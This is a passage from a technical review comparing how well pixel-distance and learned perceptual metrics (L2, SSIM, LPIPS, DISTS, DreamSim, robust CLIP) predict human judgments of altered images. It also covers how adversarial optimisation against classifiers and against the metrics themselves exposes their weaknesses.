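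Cropping two pixels from each side of a photograph 400 pixels wide and stretching the rest back to full width enlarges the content by 1%, about a third of the human threshold for noticing a change in scale. Most viewers would probably miss the crop, whereas the perturbation is visible on close inspection in a minority of the images. Yet the LPIPS distance from the original is slightly larger for the crop than for the perturbation, and 1 − SSIM is almost three times as large.

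Alabau-Bosque and colleagues derived their LPIPS cut-off using the VGG version, so it may not apply to the 2026 measurements, which used AlexNet. The ranking of the crop above the perturbation does not depend on a cut-off, and a forced-choice test with both kinds of image would show directly whether people agree with it.

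## Ranking distances by how well they predict human judgments

Several groups have collected human judgments of large sets of altered images and compared how well L2, SSIM and learned metrics predict them. The results depend heavily on what people judged: a picture's quality, which of two versions is closer to the original, whether anything changed, or whether a picture is real.

### Ratings of quality

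TID2013 contains 3,000 distorted versions of 25 photographs, with scores based on about 500,000 human judgments. IQA-PyTorch's *Performance Benchmark and Calibration* uses the same software to compare metrics on TID2013 and three other databases. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with human scores and the number of distortion types in each database.

| Metric | LIVE, 5 kinds | CSIQ, 6 kinds | TID2008, 17 kinds | TID2013, 24 kinds |
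|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| SSIM | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| FSIM | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| LPIPS | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| DISTS | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| TOPIQ | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

FSIM, the feature similarity index, is a hand-designed metric that compares edges and similar local features. TOPIQ is a neural network that gives more weight to damage on the parts of a picture that matter most to its content. It scores high because it has already learned the task being tested, since the benchmark's policy is to train such networks on quality ratings from another database, KADID-10k. LPIPS was trained on a different task, choosing the closer of two patches.

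PSNR does fairly well on the two databases with five or six kinds of distortion and worse on the two with many. This fits the earlier example of blur and noise, in which a distance can rank the images within each kind perfectly and still fail when the kinds are mixed. The number of kinds doesn't fully explain the results, because PSNR does better on TID2013 than on TID2008, which has fewer kinds.

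LPIPS predicts quality ratings better than PSNR and SSIM do on all four databases. But it does worse than FSIM on all four and worse than MS-SSIM on three, so a learned metric does not always predict ratings better than a hand-designed one.

The order of PSNR and SSIM is less certain. SSIM is ahead on three databases and behind on TID2013. PSNR's score of 0.69 on that database is in the middle of the range that Venkataramanan and colleagues found for different versions of SSIM, so which metric ranks higher there depends on the version of SSIM.

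KADID-10k has 10,125 distorted versions of 81 photographs, with 25 kinds of distortion at five levels, according to *Local SVD-Entropy Maps as a Complementary Structural Representation* (2026). *Bridging the Perception Gap in Image Super-Resolution Evaluation* (2025) reports rank correlations on KADID-10k of 0.231 for PSNR, 0.595 for SSIM and 0.741 for LPIPS. The SSIM and LPIPS values are close to those for TID2013. The PSNR value is less than half the lowest PSNR value in the table, so it should be checked before anyone relies on it.

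A quality rating also doesn't quite measure how different two images look. A viewer may like a photograph with slightly raised contrast as much as the original and rate it highly, even though the two plainly differ.

### Choices between altered patches

Zhang and colleagues asked people about difference directly, and covered far more kinds of change. They started with 20 basic distortions, including noise, blur, colour shifts, compression, shifts and warps. They made 308 more by applying these in pairs, and produced others with 96 small neural networks that reconstructed damaged patches imperfectly. They also collected the output of real programs that enlarge photographs, sharpen blurred video, colour greyscale pictures or generate frames between two existing ones.

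Online workers took about three seconds to choose which of two altered versions of a patch was closer to the original. The collection contains about 484,000 of these choices, with five answers for each example in the test sets. The table shows the percentage of human answers that each measure matched, where guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Basic distortions | Network distortions | Real programs | Average of all six test sets |
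|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 59.9 | 77.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 60.3 | 79.1 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| FSIM | 61.4 | 78.6 | 60.6 | 63.8 |
| Untrained network | 60.5 | 80.7 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| AlexNet, equal weights | 70.6 | 83.1 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 73.9 | 83.4 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| Another person | 80.8 | 84.4 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

SSIM is no better than L2 here, and FSIM, which did so well on quality ratings, is only slightly better than both. Zhang and colleagues think the likely reason is that their data includes movements, which metrics such as SSIM were not designed to handle.

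The fitted weights of LPIPS have an advantage in the first two columns because they were trained on the same kinds of distortion. On real programs, they improve AlexNet's score by only 0.3 points. Fitting a metric more closely to human judgments of one set of changes can also make it slightly worse on another. When Zhang and colleagues trained all of AlexNet on human choices, rather than just the weights, its average score on the two sets of distortions rose from 78.7% to 80.6%, but its score on real programs fell from 65.3% to 64.3%.

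LPIPS predicts human judgments better than L2, with one clear exception. On greyscale pictures that had been coloured, L2 matched 63.5% of people's answers, while LPIPS matched 62.5% with VGG and 65.3% with AlexNet.

The last row of the table needs care, because it looks like an upper limit and is not one. If a share p of people chose one version, Zhang and colleagues expect another person to match

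p² + (1 − p)²

of the answers. When five people split 4–1, this gives 68%. A metric that always picked the more popular version would match 80%, so a metric can do better than a person.

The formula also slightly overstates the human score if p comes from the same five answers, because it counts each person as agreeing with themselves. Five people guessing at random would score 60% on average instead of 50%. Correcting for this lowers the overall human score from 73.9% to about 67%, a little below LPIPS. If this correction applies, LPIPS predicts one person's choice about as well as another person would, and much of its error comes from disagreement between people.

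Workers choosing the closer patch may differ in whether they attend to colour, sharpness, position or something else. To check that the choices reflected more than such preferences, Zhang and colleagues ran a second test with a correct answer. Workers saw an original patch and an altered one for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether they were the same. They called 27.9% of the altered patches the same. A good metric should give those patches the smallest distances. Metrics that did well on the choices also did well on this test, with a correlation of 0.928 across metrics, so the ranking based on patch choices also applies to whether people see a change at all.

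### Similarity of whole pictures

A patch of 64 by 64 pixels shows edges and texture but rarely a complete object. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) therefore collected people's choices about whole generated pictures that differ in pose, viewpoint, colour, layout or the number of objects. Features from large vision networks such as DINO and CLIP predicted these choices better than LPIPS and DISTS. The DreamSim metric matched 96.16% of the choices.

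That figure is not comparable with the 69.8% for LPIPS on patches. The DreamSim data include only unanimous choices, so a perfect metric could score 100%, which no metric could come near on the patches.

Fu and colleagues found that DreamSim relies heavily on foreground objects and on what the picture shows, though it also responds to colour and layout.

A better vision network does not always make a better metric. Among the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, those whose features were better for classifying objects tended to predict people's choices between image patches better, with a correlation of 0.64. Fu and colleagues cite later work in which this link eventually disappeared as networks improved.

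### Adversarial images rated beside their originals

Results for ordinary distortions such as blur may not apply to adversarial changes, which an attacker designs to fool a classifier. For this reason, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected human ratings of adversarial images in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*. They cropped 12 photographs to 299 by 299 pixels and attacked each with six methods at five strengths, producing 360 images. All six methods, including FGSM and PGD, used the gradients of the Inception V3 classifier. The resulting changes ranged from invisible to severe.

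Eighteen people rated the images in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They knew that the original was always on the left and the altered version on the right. They rated the change from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"), over three sessions of at most 20 minutes. Fezza and colleagues averaged the 18 ratings for each image and compared them with three Lp distances and 15 other metrics, which did not include LPIPS. The table shows a selection of the results.

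| Metric | Rank correlation | Linear correlation after fitting a curve |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| L2 | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| VSI | 0.955 | 0.876 |
| FSIM | 0.943 | 0.891 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.942 | 0.858 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| L0 | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| L-infinity | 0.645 | 0.517 |

MAD (most apparent distortion) uses one model for barely visible distortions and another for obvious ones. VSI gives more weight to regions that attract the eye.

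In Fezza and colleagues' comparison of 18 metrics, L2 ties with PSNR for second place by rank correlation with human judgments, ahead of SSIM and every other structural metric. (L2 and PSNR always tie on this measure when the images are all the same size.) They conclude that Lp norms are unsuitable for measuring how visible adversarial changes are, but their results support this only for L-infinity.

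PSNR is a rescaled logarithm of L2, so its higher score in the second column (0.962, against 0.914 for L2) only means that the fitted curve suits the logarithm better. Some of L2's apparent disadvantage against other metrics in that column may have the same cause.

L2's success here is compatible with its failures at the threshold of visibility. All six attacks produce noise-like patterns, and none moves the picture or recolours it evenly. Because the noise varies so widely in strength, ranking the images mostly requires telling weak noise from strong noise, which L2 does well. L-infinity probably does badly because some attacks change nearly every value by the maximum allowed, while others make a few large changes and many small ones, so the largest change is a poor measure of the rest.

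The study also used only 12 original images. Participants knew which picture was altered, so a rating of "imperceptible" doesn't show that they would have failed to identify it in a forced choice.

### Whether people notice seven kinds of attack

Laidlaw and colleagues tested a wider variety of adversarial changes. Five of their seven attacks each limited a different quantity: L-infinity distance, L2 distance, changes to the frequency values that a JPEG file stores, how far a warp moved pixels, or how far a recolouring shifted colours. The other two limited LPIPS itself.

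Online workers took the same-or-different test that Zhang and colleagues had used, with each picture on screen for one second. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, or five per pair. The table shows how often workers answered "different" at three strengths of each attack.

| Attack | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (2, 4 and 8 out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
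| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Warp | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| LPIPS, first method | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPIPS, second method | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Workers also answered "different" for 4.1% of pairs that were identical, so several of the small changes were barely more noticeable than no change.

Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the average LPIPS distance for each of the 21 combinations of attack and strength, then correlated the 21 averages with the 21 percentages. LPIPS with a normally trained AlexNet gave the highest correlation, 0.94. Their paper shows the correlation for L2 in a bar chart without giving the number, but it was even lower than the correlation for LPIPS with an untrained network.

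Zhang and colleagues found the same order on patches, although the untrained network was only about one percentage point ahead of L2. The network's architecture, in which each filter responds to a small neighbourhood, therefore seems to help a little even before training. Training helped much more, raising agreement with human judgments from 64.3% to 68.9%.

Laidlaw and colleagues also measured the distance between each attack's images and the originals. Lp distances varied widely between kinds of attack, whereas LPIPS distances were similar for attacks that people noticed about equally often. L2 thus has the same problem with mixtures of attacks as PSNR had with mixtures of distortions.

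Much of LPIPS's 0.94 correlation, however, comes from differences in attack strength. On average, people noticed 9% of the small changes, 19% of the medium ones and 46% of the large ones. A measure that ignored the images and gave every attack the average for its strength would have a correlation of 0.83 with the 21 percentages. This is partly by design, because the researchers labelled the strengths so that changes with the same label would be similarly visible. LPIPS does better than this baseline, but the gain from 0.83 to 0.94 is less impressive than 0.94 would be on its own.

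### Adversarial images rated without their originals

In SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues obtained very different results for attacks that alter colour or regenerate the image. Their 346 participants each rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 altered by a single attack, on the scale described earlier, where +2 means "definitely real". They saw one picture at a time and might never see the original of an altered one.

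Three of the attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, NCF gives each region a colour realistic for that kind of region, and cAdv recolours the picture by manipulating a network that colours pictures. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, regenerate the picture with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. All six had to fool a classifier trained to resist small perturbations.

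People noticed the changes made by all six attacks. On average, they rated the altered pictures between 1.1 and 2.7 points lower than the unaltered ones, well outside the 0.2-point margin for calling them equivalent. Fazlija and colleagues later tested a seventh attack with 50 more participants, and its gap of 1.0 points was also outside the margin.

They then averaged the ratings of each altered picture and, separately for each attack, calculated the rank correlation between these averages and each of 15 full-reference metrics, including PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and TOPIQ.

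| Attack | Average rating, altered | Average rating, unaltered | TOPIQ's correlation | Best metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | −1.06 | 0.92 | 0.459 | TOPIQ |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 0.92 | −0.057 | PieAPP, 0.169 |
| NCF | −1.69 | 1.03 | 0.127 | PSNR, 0.149 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 1.00 | 0.267 | TOPIQ |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.59 | 0.097 | TOPIQ |
| ACA | −1.16 | 0.72 | 0.135 | TOPIQ |

TOPIQ was the best metric overall, but its correlation with human judgments exceeded 0.3 for only one attack. No metric did well on every attack. PSNR was the best metric for the NCF attack. SSIM was the worst for SemAdv, with a correlation of 0.071, although most of the other metrics did moderately well on that attack.

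Ratings of unaltered photographs fell to 0.59 among people who also saw AdvPP's pictures, compared with about 0.9 to 1.0 in the first four experiments. When alterations are harder to spot, people start to doubt genuine photographs, so their rating of one picture depends on which others they have seen.

Fazlija and colleagues conclude that no existing full-reference metric can reliably replace human judgments of imperceptibility. They call a change imperceptible if the altered picture seems as real as an unaltered one to someone without the original. Their data support the conclusion in that sense, but don't show whether a metric predicts who would see a difference between two pictures side by side.

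### Why correlations of 0.94 and near zero can both hold

Laidlaw and colleagues computed correlations across group averages, and the groups of images differed in both the kind and the strength of the attack. Fazlija and colleagues computed correlations across individual images from one attack at one setting. Averaging removes the differences between images in the same group, which are the only differences that Fazlija and colleagues measured.

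For single images in several groups, the ordinary (linear) correlation r between a metric and human answers splits into two parts:

r = r_b √(B₁B₂) + r_w √((1 − B₁)(1 − B₂))

Here r_b is the correlation between group averages, with each group weighted by its size, and r_w is the correlation within groups. B₁ is the share of the metric's variance that lies between groups, and B₂ is the same share for the human answers. Suppose r_b is 0.94, r_w is zero and both shares are 30%. The same metric on the same data then has a correlation of 0.94 over group averages, 0.28 over all single images and zero within groups.

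LPIPS may predict well that people will notice a difference in 39% of pairs at one setting and 11% at another, yet fail to predict which pairs those will be.

Random variation in the ratings further lowers correlations for single images. For NCF, about 3,050 ratings cover 1,839 pictures, or about 1.7 ratings per picture. If a quarter of the variance in single ratings reflects real differences between pictures, even a perfect metric could reach a correlation of only about 0.60 with averages of so few ratings. For cAdv and NCF, most ratings are also near the bottom of the scale, which leaves little variation to predict.

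But a shortage of ratings can't explain the result for AdvPP. Its 241 pictures received about ten ratings each, so under the same assumption a perfect metric could reach about 0.88. The average rating was also well away from either end of the scale. Still, the best metric reached only 0.097.

Fezza and colleagues also used single images rather than group averages, and even L2 reached a correlation of 0.958. They collected 18 ratings per image, tested a wide range of strengths, and showed the original on the screen. High correlations are evidently possible for single images under those conditions.

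Fazlija and colleagues' participants did not see the original pictures, which probably matters. They could only judge whether a picture looked real, whereas a full-reference metric measures how much it differs from its original. A picture can differ greatly from its original and still look real. ACA, for example, produces what are in effect new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals. TOPIQ correctly gives them the worst average score of the six attacks, yet people found them more convincing than the pictures from three other attacks. Conversely, a small change may stand out if it puts an impossible colour on a face.

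Group averages from the same study support this explanation. Across the six attacks, average TOPIQ scores and average human ratings have a rank correlation of only 0.37, so averaging alone does not produce a correlation near 0.94. Fazlija and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rate each picture on the human scale without seeing the original. Its averages have a rank correlation of 0.77 with the human ones, although it rated AdvPP's pictures as more likely real than altered and people did not. Six attacks are too few for precise estimates, but GPT-4o, which had the same task as the participants, matched their ratings more closely than TOPIQ, which performs a different task.

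None of these comparisons isolates a single cause, because the studies also used different attacks and metrics. An experimenter could isolate one by showing SCOOTER's pictures again, this time beside their originals and at several strengths, and calculating both kinds of correlation.

### Which rankings hold across tasks

The most stable result is that LPIPS predicts human judgments better than L2 does when people compare altered images with an original. This holds for ratings on all four quality databases in the IQA-PyTorch benchmark, for patch choices on average, and for how often people notice seven kinds of attack. The lead varies from 0.06 on TID2013 to 0.19 on TID2008, and L2 beats the VGG version of LPIPS on coloured greyscale patches. The lead is untested on the gradient attacks of Fezza and colleagues, where L2 did best.

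Neither L2 nor SSIM consistently predicts human judgments better. SSIM does better on three of the quality databases, L2 does better on TID2013 and on the gradient attacks, and the two perform equally well on patches. Replacing L2 with SSIM therefore does not reliably improve predictions, even though SSIM can distinguish particular pairs of images that L2 scores equally.

The order of the Lp distances also changes between experiments. L2 predicted human judgments far better than L-infinity on the gradient attacks, but L-infinity had the better (lower) ratio score in Sen and colleagues' threshold experiment, where changes to a single value greatly worsened L2's score.

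Among the more elaborate metrics, the best choice depends on the task. FSIM beats LPIPS on quality ratings but loses to it on patches, and DISTS beats LPIPS on LIVE and CSIQ but loses on both TID databases. Neural-network metrics do not reliably beat even pixel error when raters cannot see the original. PSNR predicted the ratings of NCF's pictures better than LPIPS, TOPIQ and the other twelve metrics.

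## Checking whether perceptual metrics hold up when images are optimised against them

LPIPS predicts human judgments better than L2 on most collections of altered images, but researchers did not choose those images to expose its errors. An attack that limits LPIPS distance searches a huge number of possible images for one that stays within the limit and fools a classifier. If LPIPS fails to match human judgments on even a tiny share of those images, the search may end at one of them, even if LPIPS matches human judgments well on a fixed collection.

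### Maximum differentiation

In 2008, Wang and Simoncelli proposed a way to look for such disagreements deliberately, which they called the maximum differentiation competition. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, describe it for two measures, f₁ and f₂. Starting from an image x₀, a program looks for the two images x and y that give

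the largest f₁(x) − f₁(y), subject to f₂(x) = f₂(y) = f₂(x₀)

The two images are then equal under f₂ and as far apart as possible under f₁. People look at both and say which has changed more. If they see a large difference in the direction f₁ predicts, f₂ has failed on this pair. If the images look equally changed, f₁ has failed. The experimenter then swaps the measures and repeats the test.

The patch from the earlier SSIM example, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, shows what such a search would find. The table treats the patch as a single SSIM window.

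| Held fixed | One extreme | Other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error of 10 | 10 added to every pixel (SSIM 0.995) | Contrast halved (SSIM 0.821) |
| SSIM of 0.896 | Contrast reduced by 40% (error of 7.9) | 61 added to every pixel (error of 61) |

If people think the patch with halved contrast has changed much more than the slightly brighter one, L2 fails the first test. If they think adding 61 levels is a much larger change than losing 40% of the contrast, SSIM fails the second. Both measures can fail. A few pairs can reveal a serious fault, but not how often it occurs in ordinary images.

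Sharif and colleagues ran something close to the first test when they compared high-SSIM and low-SSIM images at the same L2 distance, and L2 failed it. They did not run the reverse test with viewers, but they give two illustrations of how SSIM can fail. One is the face swap described earlier. In the other, photographs of two different animals had an SSIM of 0.89, while a noisy copy of one photograph scored only 0.77 with its original. The animals are obviously different, so an SSIM of 0.89 doesn't guarantee that two images show the same thing. People would probably judge the noisy copy to be more similar to its original than the photograph of the other animal is, but this has not been tested.

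### Manipulating LPIPS in both directions

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, attacked LPIPS on 30 photographs. They measured the LPIPS distance between each photograph and a slightly noisy copy. They then altered the photograph to bring it as close as possible, in L2, to an unrelated picture, while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original within that limit. With the VGG version of LPIPS, the results were on average 16.2 times as far from the original in L2 as the noisy copy was, and the published examples look very different from the originals. The SqueezeNet version did little better, at 15.2 times.

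The opposite attack kept the L2 distance small and made the LPIPS distance as large as possible. The LPIPS distance reached 3.12 times the average between different photographs in the set with VGG, and 1.74 times with SqueezeNet. By LPIPS, a picture that looked almost unchanged was therefore farther from its original than unrelated photographs typically are.

The first attack shows that images with a small LPIPS distance can look different, and the second shows that images can look alike despite a large LPIPS distance. Kettunen and colleagues judged what people would see by inspecting the images themselves and by using L2 distance. That is enough to establish failures this obvious, but the factor of 16.2 measures how much the pixels changed rather than how much of the change people would see.

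They also examined very small changes v, for which LPIPS is approximately ½vᵀHv. H is a matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues show how sensitive LPIPS is to changes in different directions. Over ten photographs, the largest eigenvalue was on average about 112 million times the smallest. Two small changes with the same LPIPS distance can differ in L2 by the square root of that ratio, a factor of about 10,600. People's L2 thresholds for one photograph in the experiment by Sen and colleagues also differed at least ninefold, so unequal sensitivity is not in itself a fault. But LPIPS hardly responds to changes in some directions, and the first attack suggests that people can see those changes.

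### Faint changes that reverse a ranking

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, measured how often a faint change reverses a metric's ranking of two altered versions of an image patch. They used 12,227 sets from the LPIPS patch collection on which all five people had chosen the same version as closer to the original. The attacks altered the version that the metric ranked as closer, to make the metric rank it as farther away. One attack, PGD, could change each pixel value by at most just under 4/255. Another could change only one pixel, but by any amount.

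| Measure | Agreed with people before the attack | Of those, reversed by PGD | Agreed both before and after PGD | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 80% | 24% | 61% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 38% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92% | 78% | 20% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 90% | 88% | 11% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 72% | 67% |

LPIPS matches human judgements much better than L2 on the original images, but much worse once images are optimised against the metrics. DISTS withstands PGD attacks best, but changing a single pixel can reverse two thirds of its correct rankings.

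Nobody asked people to judge the attacked patches. Ghildyal and Liu assume that human choices would stay the same, based on the small pixel errors and their own inspection. This is reasonable for PGD, because the original judgements were unanimous and a faint change is unlikely to reverse them. It is less certain for the one-pixel attack, since a drastic change to one pixel may be noticeable in a 64 by 64 patch.

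Rankings reverse under L2 for a simpler reason than under LPIPS. Adding a perturbation δ to a distorted image changes its L2 distance from the original by at most ‖δ‖₂, so a faint perturbation can reverse an L2 ranking only if the two distorted images were already almost equally far from the original. LPIPS has no comparably tight bound, so a faint perturbation can reverse its ranking even when the two distances differ widely.

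Attacks on one metric carry over only partly to others. Ghildyal and Liu selected 2,726 patches whose warped versions had reversed the rankings by the AlexNet version of LPIPS. The same warps reversed 6% of the correct rankings by the VGG version and by DISTS, and 4% of those by L2 and SSIM. Adding 20 steps of PGD against the AlexNet version raised these figures to 43% for VGG, 33% for DISTS, 26% for SSIM and 12% for L2. A second metric can therefore detect some manipulation of the first, but the two may fail together, especially if they use similar networks.

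### What people see when LPIPS sets the budget

People did judge images from attacks that used LPIPS as a budget, in the same-or-different test by Laidlaw and colleagues. Both of their methods searched for an image that a classifier gets wrong within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. The first takes small steps and moves the image back inside the limit whenever it leaves. The second maximises

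classifier's error − λ × max(0, d − ε)

where d is the LPIPS distance and ε the limit. It raises λ tenfold whenever the result is still too far away.

The small, medium and large versions of both attacks had LPIPS limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, on the square-root scale described earlier. At the limit of 0.5, people noticed the second method's changes 27% of the time and the first's 9% of the time, so attacks with the same LPIPS limit can differ in how visible their changes are. Some of the gap may arise because an attack can stop before reaching the limit.

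Still, viewers missed most of these changes when they saw the images for one second, whereas Kettunen and colleagues produced very different pictures at a small LPIPS distance. The two results are compatible because the searches had different goals. Laidlaw and colleagues looked for images that fool a classifier, which doesn't require a visible change. Kettunen and colleagues looked for images that differed as much as possible from the original while staying within an LPIPS limit. The viewer results thus describe two particular attacks on classifiers, and don't guarantee that every image within the same limit looks similar.

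### Metrics built to resist manipulation

Kettunen and colleagues built a more resistant metric, E-LPIPS, by averaging LPIPS over many random transformations, so an attack has to find a change that works under nearly all of them. Each transformation shifts, flips, recolours or shrinks both images in the same way, and randomly switches off about 1% of the network's responses. E-LPIPS also compares more layers, including the pixels themselves. On the first attack, the images moved only 3.0 times as far as the noisy copy, compared with about 16 times for ordinary LPIPS.

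E-LPIPS gained this resistance with little loss of agreement with people. It matched 69.2% of human choices between patches, compared with 68.7% for the VGG version of LPIPS and 70.1% for the SqueezeNet version. However, it needs much more computation. Kettunen and colleagues recommend averaging at least 300 runs for a precise distance, and each run is about 10% slower than LPIPS. E-LPIPS also did poorly in the later transfer test, where the warps reversed 21% of its correct rankings, compared with 6% for LPIPS with VGG.

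Shifting an image slightly is a simpler test of stability. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) showed 30 people two 256-pixel-wide crops of the same photograph, offset by 0 to 9 pixels, and asked whether they were the same. People answered "same" for 93% of identical pairs, 81% of pairs shifted by one pixel, 56% at two pixels and 35% at three. They knew that some pairs contained a shift, and content that appeared or vanished at the edges may have helped them notice it. So a one-pixel shift is hard to see, but most of these viewers could see a three-pixel shift.

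Ghildyal and Liu then shifted both altered versions in each set of patches and counted how many rankings changed. At full size, a one-pixel shift reversed 3.6% of rankings by L2, 3.2% by SSIM and 2.8% by LPIPS. At three pixels, the figures were 10.8%, 13.7% and 3.8%. E-LPIPS changed about 5.8% of its rankings at every shift from one to three pixels, which suggests that its random transformations, rather than the shift, caused many of the reversals.

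They also redesigned LPIPS, mainly by blurring the network's response maps before the network shrinks them. The new version changed only 0.6% of its rankings at one pixel and 1.5% at three. It matched 70.5% of human choices, against 70.7% for an ordinary LPIPS they retrained the same way.

Another approach limits how fast the metric can change. A network φ is 1-Lipschitz if ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖₂ ≤ ‖x − y‖₂ for all images x and y. If the metric is the L2 distance between two outputs of such a network, adding a perturbation δ to one image changes the score by at most ‖δ‖₂, just as with pixel L2. When the metric is used to judge which of two versions is closer to an original, perturbing the original changes both distances, so their order can't reverse if they differ by more than 2‖δ‖₂. LipSim, which uses a Lipschitz-bounded network that was trained to imitate DreamSim, provides a proven guarantee of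 this kind.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, compared LipSim with metrics based on robust versions of CLIP. One way to train these networks is to minimise

max ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖₂², over all δ with an L-infinity size of at most 4/255

where φ₀ is the original CLIP network and φ is the new one. The new network thus learns to give an altered picture the output that CLIP gave the unaltered one. A second method, TeCoA, uses labelled photographs instead.

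The table shows how often each metric matched people's choices, first on DreamSim's whole pictures and then on the LPIPS patches. The attacks altered the original by up to 4/255 in L-infinity or 3 in L2.

| Metric | Pictures, no attack | Pictures, L-infinity attack | Pictures, L2 attack | Patches, no attack | Patches, L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
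| LPIPS trained on attacks | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP (TeCoA) | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| Robust CLIP (first method), tuned on DreamSim's data | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

LipSim's guarantee lowers its agreement with human judgements on whole pictures to 11 points below DreamSim's. Robust training instead raises CLIP's agreement, by 5 points on pictures and 6 on patches, even without an attack. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that carry no meaning for people. But on attacked patches, even the best of these metrics does worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

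The human answers again come from the unaltered images. Croce and colleagues assume that people would make the same choices on the attacked images because the changes are small in Lp distance, so their test of perceptual metrics itself relies on an Lp budget to represent human vision. This assumption is safer than assuming the changes are invisible, because people may notice a faint change without changing their choice.

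These scores also measure only whether faint changes disturb the metric. Croce and colleagues looked for different pictures that a metric treats as alike. They started from plain grey and adjusted the pixels until the network's output matched that of a photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result looked like noise, but with robust CLIP it was a recognisable version of the photograph. They published pictures that show the difference but did not measure it with viewers.

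### What to report about an altered image

An Lp distance has practical advantages that none of these metrics share. It takes one pass over the pixels, and two laboratories that use the same images and pixel range will get the same number. An attacker can't make the formula return the wrong size for a pixel change, but can exploit its weak link to vision, as the hand-edited digits of Sharif and colleagues showed. Verifying that a change stays within an Lp budget is therefore not evidence that people can't see it.

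A single norm is an incomplete description even of pixel changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, fixed the L1 budget of several attacks and capped the change to any one value. In 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success, while the median largest change fell by 80%. They report how widely each perturbation spreads as ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which is 1 for a change to a single value and n for an equal change to n values. At selected caps on ImageNet, LPIPS and DISTS were also lower. Shirian and colleagues call these metrics supporting measurements, which is appropriate because a lower score doesn't establish that the perturbation is less visible to people.

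A full report would contain three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Details to give | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | p, pixel range, image size, the budget and the distances reached | How much the pixel values changed |
| Perceptual metric | Version, network, image size and whether the attack used the metric | A prediction of human judgment, for images like those on which people have tested the metric |
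| Viewer study | Question, display, viewing time, false alarms, number of answers and choice of images | What these viewers could see or recognise under these conditions |

If an attack searched for images with low LPIPS, a low LPIPS score shows only that the search succeeded. A score from a metric the attack did not use is better evidence, though the transfer results show that such a metric can fail too. Requiring an image to satisfy both a norm and a metric can exclude some visible changes. But as Sharif and colleagues point out, it also excludes any unnoticeable rotation that either one would exclude alone.

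The viewer study should use the final images, including those on which the norm and the metric disagree most. Zhang, Li and colleagues show how to build people into the search itself. They attacked models that rate a picture's quality without seeing the original, by maximising

−D(x, x₀) + λ(f(x) − q)²

where D is a full-reference measure such as L-infinity, SSIM, LPIPS or DISTS, f is the quality model and q is the human rating of the starting image x₀. Different values of λ give weaker and stronger changes. Viewers then compared each result with the starting image, and the researchers kept the one that changed the model's rating most while viewers still failed to tell it from x₀ at least 75% of the time. All four quality models proved vulnerable. The procedure needs many human answers, but it sets the limit separately for each picture and each kind of change, which no fixed budget in these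 studies does.
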